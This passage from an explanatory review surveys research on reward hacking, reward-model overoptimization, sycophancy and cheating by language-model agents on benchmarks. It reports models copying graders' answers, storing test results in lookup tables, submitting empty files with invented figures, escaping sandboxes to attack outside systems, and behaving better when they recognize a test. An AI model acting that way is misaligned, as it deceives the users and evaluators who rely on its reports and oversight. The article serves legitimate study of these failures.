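The researchers trained models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. Before training, all four scored poorly on both the observed and hidden rewards. In Absent Supervisor, the smaller models had a hidden reward near zero after training. At 7 billion parameters, two of three runs reached about 10 on the hidden reward and 25 on the observed one. At 14 billion, the rewards were about 25 and 40, though the researchers stopped those runs early to save money. The larger model thus did more of what the designer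 wanted, but the gap between the two rewards stayed at about 15 points.

In Boat Race, models of every size learned to step back and forth. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. A much larger model that completed laps without any training on the task got an observed reward of 24, so the intended behaviour earned slightly more observed reward. The trained models didn't find it because they settled on the first strategy that worked. Çağatan and Zhao tried crediting individual steps, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their own history, and rewarding more varied output, but none of these solved the problem. This failure came from weak search, so a stronger optimizer might have avoided it.

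The researchers also tested untrained models in Boat Race without telling them the goal. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which answers without extended reasoning, had a hidden reward of −9.06. Telling it to complete laps raised this to 21.96. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a reasoning model of the same size, reached 48.42 without being told the goal. The Instruct model scored −10.2 when given as much room to write as the Thinking model, so the extra room did not account for the difference.

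Çağatan and Zhao conclude that leaving the goal unstated is not the main problem, because a capable model can infer it from the grid. But the Instruct model's observed reward was −19.94 when the goal was unstated, so it was also failing at the proxy, which doesn't seem like reward hacking. The comparison is better evidence that a clear instruction and better reasoning can both help, and that reasoning helped more here. GPT-5-mini, which also reasons, still fell into the back-and-forth loop and had a hidden reward of 12.66.

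### Easy exploits and difficult ones

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of model sizes, from 2 to 32 billion parameters. The models received an image and a question, and had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusing. A better reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer, and a variant of it gave extra credit for mentioning things in the image. A much larger model then judged which responses were reward hacking.

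| Parameters | Form only | Form and answer | Form, answer and image keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less under all three rewards. The gap between the worst and best rewards also shrank, from 17 percentage points at 2 billion parameters to 6 at 32 billion. Adding image keywords made results slightly worse at every size, because a model could name objects without properly processing the image.

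Using a larger model did not make the worst reward safe. With that reward, 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses were worse than its responses before reinforcement learning. With the reward that checked answers, the average response improved at every model size, but 26.4% of responses still got worse at 32 billion parameters.

The trend also depended on the training algorithm. In a separate test, the researchers gave a large reward for one exact refusal phrase and a penalty for everything else. With DAPO, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion, while with RLOO it stayed at 67–68%.

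*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports the opposite trend with model size. Under a fixed proxy, the hacking rate was 48% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 65% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The paper also scores how well each model could predict what the evaluator would accept and explain how to exploit it. That score rose from 0.62 to 0.78, and visible hacking appeared only in models that had some of this ability.

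The two results may differ because one exploit was harder to find. Any model can refuse a question, so a larger model had no advantage in hacking Yao and colleagues' reward, and it may have been better at recognizing when an answer was appropriate. A weak model can't find an exploit that requires working out how its evaluator behaves. The studies also used different tasks and models, so this is only a plausible explanation.

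### Reward models

A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. To measure how the true quality of responses changes as a language model optimizes the reward model's score, researchers would normally have to keep asking people to judge the responses, which is expensive.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton avoided this cost by replacing the people with a "gold standard" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose preferences counted as the truth by definition. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of the labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy and checked the results with the gold standard.

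They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

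The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly errors in the proxy undo that improvement. Both depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods.

If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at 1 when $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$ and returns to zero at $d = 4$. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the gain peaks when choosing from about 150 responses. Choosing from 24 million would be no better than taking the first response. For reinforcement learning, the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, instead of twice.

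Gao and colleagues proposed the formula for best-of-$n$ after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies were safer because $\beta$ fell steadily as they grew. In the example, halving $\beta$ while keeping $\alpha$ fixed would raise the gain at $d = 4$ from zero to 2. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. A KL penalty, the usual safeguard, acted like stopping training earlier and didn't improve the best achievable trade-off.

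Developers can also collect new preferences and retrain the reward model along the way. If they split the same total distance into $k$ equal rounds, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in each round, the formula for reinforcement learning gives

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k .$$

The last term is the benefit of revision. It grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to ten helps as much as going from ten to a hundred. Gao and colleagues derived this benefit but did not test it, and they expect it to stop at some point.

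Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Their gold standard had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies learned from up to 300,000 comparisons. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of $K$, they found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}} .$$

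Comparisons can identify good responses only among those they cover, and if quality is normally distributed, the best response improves very slowly as the number of responses grows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the optimization pressure, measured by KL divergence, that the data can support, but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Each additional unit of KL divergence requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons, so the number needed to keep a reward model sound grows quickly with pressure, at least if the developer's only remedy is to collect more comparisons of the same kind.

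### Does a larger model over-optimize more?

Gao and colleagues also trained models of two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, which bears more directly on whether stronger optimizers do worse. The larger model gained less because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. They had expected the larger model to over-optimize sooner. They acknowledge that two sizes can't establish a trend.

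Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested models of four sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained their models to write stories, with a language model judging which of two stories was better. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on readers' votes on Reddit. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first.

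With a judge that gave only verdicts, larger models reached higher gold ratings. With a reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter model reached the highest peak rating of the four models, but its rating began to decline after about 130 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter model peaked at about 320 steps, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the run, at around 460. A developer who stopped training at the peak would do best with the largest model, but would have to stop much sooner. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that a faster optimizer sooner leaves the neighbourhood in which a proxy is safe to optimize.

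The reasoning judges were more accurate on ordinary pairs of stories but usually produced worse writers, so accuracy on a fixed test was a poor guide to how well a judge would withstand optimization. The judge's size was a more reliable guide. Among judges that gave only verdicts, a 14-billion-parameter one trained a 4-billion-parameter writer better than any smaller one.

The gold standard in this study may have been vulnerable too. When a 4-billion-parameter judge trained a 4-billion-parameter writer without reasoning, 94% of the stories at the writer's best-rated stage had the same opening line, which no reader would want. The gold standard also gave only verdicts, so it may have shared weaknesses with the judges that seemed to do best. A different model compared stories from writers trained under the two kinds of judge and picked the verdict-only ones in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even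 split.

### When people are the judges

A synthetic gold standard leaves out the difference between what people approve of and what they want. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured that difference for tasks with known answers. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. For the questions, they used two reward models trained on human judgments, one of them based on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

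People then judged output from before and after training, with three minutes per answer and ten per program. Their approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share of correct output barely changed. They also became much more likely to accept incorrect output.

| Task and reward | Wrong output accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
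| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not trying less hard. But these programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the kind of test that people write. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. When answering questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

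A control experiment suggests that the reward caused the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true correctness instead of approval, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the study compared two points, before and after training. It shows that optimizing harder for approval can make failures harder to notice, but not how this effect changes with model size. Evaluators with more time would probably have caught more errors.

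### The GPT-4o update

A similar fault reached the public in April 2025. After an OpenAI update, GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used, began telling people what they wanted to hear, which is known as *sycophancy*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the sycophantic GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often reveals a bad answer, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

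Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and sided with the users. The user trial was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in it.

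OpenAI completed the release on a Friday and recognized the problem by Sunday. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The immediate repair was easy, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so the problem affected many people within a few days. A lasting repair required new tests and a rule that bad behaviour could block a release even when its metrics were good.

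The update changed the reward rather than the strength of the optimizer, so it is weak evidence about the trend. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured how the compute needed to correct sycophancy changes with model size, using models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.89, so a model ten times larger needed about eight times as much. Canale treats an exponent below 1 as a sign that correction takes relatively less compute as models grow, but the estimate was too uncertain to show whether the exponent is below 1. For false answers the exponent was −0.05, so correcting a larger model took about as much compute as correcting a small one. These figures come from a pilot study with simple two-choice tests, and they measure the compute used for training once someone has noticed the fault.

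### Comparing the curves

| What increased | Effect on the intended result | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | Fell for five of nine rewards, suddenly for four | Pan and colleagues |
| Model size, 1.5 to 14 billion | Rose in Absent Supervisor, stayed near zero in Boat Race | Çağatan and Zhao |
| Model size, 2 to 32 billion | Less hacking | Yao and colleagues |
| Model size, 7 to 14 billion | More hacking | *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* |
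| Distance from the starting model | Rose, then fell | *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* |
| Model size, 1.2 to 6 billion | Peaked at about the same distance | *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* |
| Model size, 0.6 to 8 billion | Rose with verdict-only judges; higher peak but earlier decline with a reasoning judge | Raychev and colleagues |
| Training for approval | Correctness barely changed | Wen and colleagues |

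The most consistent finding is that optimizing one model harder against a fixed proxy first improves the intended result and then worsens it. The independent, light-tailed errors described earlier would never cause the decline, but a proxy that omits something or fails on unfamiliar options could. Developers who can measure the intended result during training don't need to predict the peak exactly, because they can stop when the result starts to drop. Without that measurement they would have no warning, since the proxy's score keeps rising.

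Increasing the size of the model has no consistent effect. Canale found the same inconsistency in earlier research. For example, when models learned from preference data without a separate reward model, one with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimized less than one with 1 billion. Size probably has opposing effects, since a larger model can find more exploits but also starts closer to what people want and can do more of the real task. The net effect would depend on how hard the exploit is to find and how hard the task is to do properly.

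Most of these comparisons also cover only two to five sizes from one family of models, so they could easily miss a sudden shift like the ones in the traffic simulation. The largest model trained in any of them had 32 billion parameters. Comparisons of released agents include much stronger systems, but those systems differ in many ways besides capability.

### Faults that researchers planted

Pan and colleagues chose faulty rewards on purpose, so their result of five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. Planted faults show what an optimizer may do when a reward is seriously flawed. But the fault alone doesn't determine the result, as Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Countdown-Code*, where the fault was unusually obvious.

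The models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and received one file with the problem and another with the test that checked the answer. A model could edit both files, so it could earn the reward by changing the target or making the test accept any answer. Of the eight models trained on this reward, only two learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the arithmetic.

The researchers then trained models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model before giving them the same training as before. They had kept every example that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% that cheated. After this, most of the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters learned to cheat, and one did so in 96% of its final attempts. The reward, the loophole and the size of the models hadn't changed, but the models had now already been trained on some examples of cheating. A developer who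 judged this reward by the behavior of models that hadn't seen those examples would have thought it fairly safe.

Planted faults also tend to be more extreme than accidental ones. Few developers would knowingly use Yao and colleagues' worst reward, which favoured refusing every question. The same study's more ordinary reward, which checked the answer, improved the average response at every size. Wen and colleagues' reward models for question answering are closer still to normal practice, and the damage they did was less visible than a car stuck on a ramp. About as many answers were correct as before, but people were worse at telling which answers were correct.

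## Comparisons of language-model agents

Researchers compare released agents by giving each one the same task in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that logs what the agent does. The task has an automatic check, and usually a way to pass it without doing the work. If stronger models passed it that way more often, that would suggest that objectives get harder to specify as models improve.

### What researchers knew in 2025

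In June 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported reward hacking in recent leading models. The cases included models that found leaked solutions or copied the grader's answers, according to *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026). ImpossibleBench, also from 2025, used coding tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, so a model could pass only by cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) points out that this setup measures whether a model can cheat when there is no honest solution, whereas most real tasks have one.

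In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", meaning that it suggested a real tendency but had serious gaps. Only two of the studies addressed it, the rates were low, and nobody had confirmed that the behaviour arises under natural conditions. Several larger comparisons followed in 2026.

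### Programs that pass the visible tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a program that reads a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. For each task, the agents received a written specification and an average of 59 tests, each covering one feature. The researchers held out an average of 93 more tests that combined the same features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test might do both in a single query. The specification required such combinations, and a reference program passed every test.

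The proxy gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of held-out tests passed. Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, so nearly all the variation came from the held-out tests. Zhao and colleagues measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and they call this measure coarse. Models with higher scores had smaller gaps, but no model's gap was zero. Claude Code, a tool running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, still had gaps of 43 to 48 points.

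Three programs show how different the causes of a gap can be.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, genuine attempt | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| C compiler, stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Database, features built separately | 100% | 35% | 65 |

The two compilers came from the same run. A search program called AIDE repeatedly prompted OpenAI's agent Codex for new versions and kept building on whichever version scored best on the visible tests. Codex first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines. Later it ran the visible tests through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up the answers. AIDE selected the lookup program because it scored higher. If the search had stopped sooner, the user would have received a flawed but real compiler.

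Longer searches did not close the gap in general either. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the worst gaps often grew.

### Gaming or inability

Deliberate exploits like the table of answers were rare. Far more often, an agent built features that didn't work together, though each worked on its own, or it missed unusual cases. In the database, for example, the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from joining two tables. Zhao and colleagues count the resulting gap as reward hacking but say the agent was not hacking deliberately. A programmer who didn't know how to design a large system could easily make the same mistake.

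*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) also gives a reason to keep the two apart. The researchers gave agents programming problems on which they could easily cheat, for example by editing the test files, and compared ways of detecting it. A language model judging the agents' work was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating, and held-out tests added very little.

Zhao and colleagues tried to separate the causes by showing the agents some tests that combined features. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents could already build a coherent database, but no score had rewarded them for it. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. The researchers conclude that those combinations were simply hard to build. That can't be the whole explanation if the visible score included the new tests, because an agent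 that couldn't combine features would have failed those tests too, narrowing the gap. Some agents may have fitted their code to the tests they could see.

The smaller gaps of stronger models are therefore mostly evidence of better programming, and little evidence of whether stronger models are less inclined to exploit a test. A weak model's gap still harms the user just as much whatever its cause, because the visible tests suggest that the program works.

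### Longer programs

The gap also tended to grow with the amount of code a task required. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. A gap of 100 means an agent passed every visible test and no held-out one. The fitted trend with size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

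In a larger program, many more combinations of features can go wrong. Ten features form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so testing each feature once covers a smaller share of what a larger program must do. The benchmark's design probably made this worse. Its longest tasks needed about nine times as much code as its shortest but had almost the same number of visible tests (54 and 53 on average). Some of the increase may therefore come from testing larger programs less thoroughly, and a developer who wrote more tests for them might see a smaller increase.

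Developers tend to give stronger models longer tasks, which could cancel the benefit of using them. Suppose a new model lowers the worst gaps by 15 points on the same tasks, but its users then give it programs three times as long. At 27 points per tenfold increase in length, the longer programs add back $27 \times \log_{10} 3 \approx 13$ points. Users could trust a passed test only slightly more than before.

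### Shortcuts beside an honest solution

Thaman tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on multi-step tasks, such as searching logs or training a small prediction model. Each task had an honest solution and a shortcut that might exist in a real workplace. Software searched each run's log for exploits. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found that 94% of the flags were correct. A check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits.

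In one task, an agent had to pick out certain entries from a large log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found a file containing the grader's list and copied it, finishing in two steps. The answer was correct, so a user who looked only at the result would have seen nothing wrong. When Thaman removed access to the file, o3 picked out the entries itself. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a model and report its accuracy. It read the program that checked submissions, found that it never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file in place of the model, along with invented figures.

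Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman did not rank the models by a separate measure of capability, but this range does not suggest that more capable models exploit more, since Sonnet 4.5 is a later and generally stronger agent than R1-Zero. The samples were small, with 180 tasks per model, 40 of them single and the rest in 35 chains of up to seven. A rate of 13.9% would correspond to 25 exploits, and a model with a true rate of 1 or 2% could well show none.

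The comparison closest to an experiment is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share the same design and initial training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's exploit rate was 13.9%, against 0.6% for V3, and was higher on all four kinds of task. Thaman notes that the whole of the later training differed, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause. The examples of good answers, which R1-Zero did not receive, might also have discouraged exploits in V3. Still, the two rates differed by a factor of more than 20, so a model's size and initial training data cannot determine the rate by themselves.

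Thaman also made the environment harder to exploit, for example by keeping the grader's files out of reach. The exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points (87.7% in relative terms), which implies a drop from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed as many tasks as before. This simple fix works only if the agents cannot get past the barriers. When containment fails, a test can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Faisal (2026) recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

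### Harder tasks

Models that almost never used exploits on Thaman's standard tasks used them more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests the models' training suppresses exploits only while an honest solution is manageable.

If that is right, a falling cheating rate can be misleading. Suppose a model cheats on half of the tasks it can't solve honestly and on none of the others. A weak version that can't solve 40 out of 100 tasks honestly cheats on 20 of them. A stronger version that can't solve 10 honestly cheats on five, so the rate falls from 20% to 5% even though the model still cheats on half of the tasks it can't solve honestly. On a new set of 100 tasks, if the stronger version can't solve 40 honestly, the rate returns to 20%.

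Gui looked for this behaviour on 20 real repairs to Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, three large open-source projects. The developers had already published a fix for each. Gui removed the fix from the agents' copy of the software and cut off their internet access, so they could not find it anywhere. The agents could read the code and plan a repair, but not change anything. Each model tried every task three times, and Gui counted the tasks on which the model searched for the published fix.

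Nearly all of the eight models did so on some tasks. None did so on two of the easiest, correcting an email address and adding a missing label to an image format. More models tended to attempt it on harder tasks. Gui judged difficulty by how much the models' results varied between runs, which picks out tasks at the limit of what they can do.

A ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, made almost no attempts. Gui's software flagged it on one task, where the search was probably ordinary engineering. The other models show no clear trend with capability. On the nine remaining FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, Kimi K2.7 Code never looked for the fix, while the newer Kimi K3 looked for it on three. GLM-5.3 also looked for it on three, and its lighter version, GLM-5.3 Flash, did so on five. These counts are very small, and Gui did not intend them as a ranking. The study also left out OpenAI's models for technical reasons.

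Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut during reinforcement learning, in environments where someone had left the answer available. The study did not examine their training, so this is a guess, but it would explain why they kept looking for answers that weren't there. Such a search can serve the user's interests, for example when an agent finds the official fix for a known software fault. Here it counts as cheating because the task was meant to test whether the agent could work out the repair itself.

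### Gray Swan's tracker

The widest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. It covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
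| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Four open-weight models had rates between 16.6% and 44.1%. The margins of error are wide (the plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), so the order of the leading models means little, but chance could not explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

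Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include tampering with a scorer and also reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary. One agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. An agent could do that through carelessness, without any interest in its score, and a more capable agent would presumably be more careful.

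The published results don't include a measure of capability. Newer models mostly did better than older ones from the same company, and the worst results include Gemini 3.8 Flash, a light model from an earlier generation. But the developer seems to matter at least as much. The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, while the Gemini 4 models, also among the most capable available, range from 8.0% to 19.5%.

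Rates also depend on the kind of task. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises. All but one of the models cheated, and 37.1% of passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of its records from similar exercises. The two studies used different models and counted different things, but such a large gap suggests that some low rates reflect a less thorough search for cheating.

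Cheating can also distort measurements of capability. In the same study, models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, and one model passed five times as many as it solved honestly. A researcher who ranked these models by passes would overrate the ones that cheated most, and could then find that higher-ranked models cheat more even if capability and cheating were unrelated.

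### Training against known tricks

Developers keep trying to reduce reward hacking after they release a model. NIST explains that companies using reinforcement learning have to design training tasks carefully so that models don't settle on unintended solutions. Once a trick becomes known, a company can block it in training or penalize it. Gui thinks this has happened with Claude. Earlier versions reportedly looked up the finished fixes for problems in a well-known set of coding tests, but the recent version almost never tried to.

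A newer model therefore differs from its predecessor in at least two ways. It is more capable, and its developer has had longer to remove known faults. Claude's rate on Gray Swan's test fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, for example, but it isn't possible to tell from these figures how much each difference contributed. Companies don't publish how much work they put into removing faults, so outsiders can't adjust for it.

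If effort explains most of the decline, models should improve more on familiar tricks than on unfamiliar ones. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found some signs of this. On an unfinished benchmark of "honeypots", tasks with a deliberately planted temptation, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. Peralice then gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task with an accidental flaw in its scoring and a target that was hard to reach honestly, and the model exploited the flaw. Peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and has improved mainly on honeypots it can recognize. This rests on a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

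Other evidence also shows that newer models don't improve on everything. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when asked only to complete a simulated cybersecurity test, attacked systems outside the test more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had. The institute had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. Two months later, the updated GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate on Gray Swan's tracker. OpenAI may have fixed the problem by then, or the two tests may measure different things.

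The difficulty of specifying an objective also includes the developer's work. A user who writes a careless instruction for GPT-6.2 Astra may get a good result because OpenAI has already spent months making such instructions safer. The user sees fewer failures, but the company takes on the work of repair, which may even grow. A fairer test of capability would give models of several sizes the same training and then try them on exploits that none of them had seen. The experiments with controlled scales came closer to this, but they used much weaker models.

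### Agents that recognize a test

These rates all come from tests, where a model that behaves better when it thinks someone is checking would look safer than it is. Training could produce such a model. In July 2026 Højmark and colleagues reported that models sided more with their grader as reinforcement learning went on. A model that has learned to please its grader would stop cheating wherever it expects the grader to object, but it might still cheat where it expects the grader not to notice. Evaluators could not tell from its score whether it cared about the task.

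Peralice's test is a small example of a model behaving differently when told it is being tested. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one honeypot, but in 7% when peralice added a line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

The drop is large, but it was measured in one environment, and peralice chose the line because it had seemed the most revealing in an earlier test. The result shows that a single sentence about testing can change Fable 5.2's measured rate by a factor of five, which was not true of the previous model. It doesn't prove that Fable 5.2 was hiding anything, because the line may also have worked as an instruction. Someone who reads that a task measures behaviour may conclude that the method matters as well as the score. Minh Hoang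 (2026) found in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* that clearer wording can have a similar effect without mentioning a benchmark.

Anthropic's own tests suggest that such effects may be common. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which investigators examined the model's internal workings as well as its words. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped one of its choices. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the other results for the effect.

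Recognizing a test could either increase or reduce gaming. It increased gaming by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the models in Gui's study. The model noticed that its task looked like a benchmark, reasoned that people who build benchmarks sometimes leave the fix in the project's files, and went looking for it.

Evidence in this area also goes out of date quickly. Uuk and colleagues judged that the evidence up to mid-2025 leaned slightly against situational awareness, a model's broader ability to understand what it is and what situation it is in.

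More capable agents can also make cheating harder to spot afterwards. When peralice first read the runs flagged as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations were so convincing that the automatic grader seemed to be wrong. But the grader was right. The code used slightly different numbers from the ones Fable 5.2 had reported, and the difference changed what the solution did.

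## Objectives stated in ordinary language

People who use language-model agents usually describe the task in a few sentences instead of writing a reward function, and they expect the agent to fill in the rest as a colleague would. If the agent understands people well enough, this could remove much of the difficulty of specifying objectives. People debated whether it would before language models existed, but experiments can now test parts of that debate.

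### A wish that kept needing repairs

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines a machine that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. Its user wants to rescue their elderly mother from a burning building. The machine doesn't understand English, so the user picks her out with a photograph and tells it to maximize her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If the user adds that the building must not explode, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

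Each repair excludes one bad outcome and leaves many more, because the user cares about many things that aren't in the wish, such as her health and her state of mind. People don't think to state these conditions because they would never consider a plan that violated them. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A complete description of someone's values would be finite but very long.

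Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) quotes a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bensinger argued that making an AI clever enough to understand a wish would not solve the problem of specifying its goals. Programmers have to write those goals while their own understanding of human values is imperfect. The AI may later understand human values better than they do, but it will still pursue the goals they wrote. They can't just tell it to adopt better goals once it is wise enough, because they would have to code that instruction too.

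This assumes that programmers write the goals before the AI understands language. But a language model learns a great deal about what people mean before its developer trains it to behave in a particular way.

### The dispute over GPT-4

Barnett separates two problems. The first, specification or outer alignment, is to produce a function that judges how good any outcome is about as reliably as an ordinary person would. The second, which is mostly inner alignment, is to make an AI care about maximizing that function.

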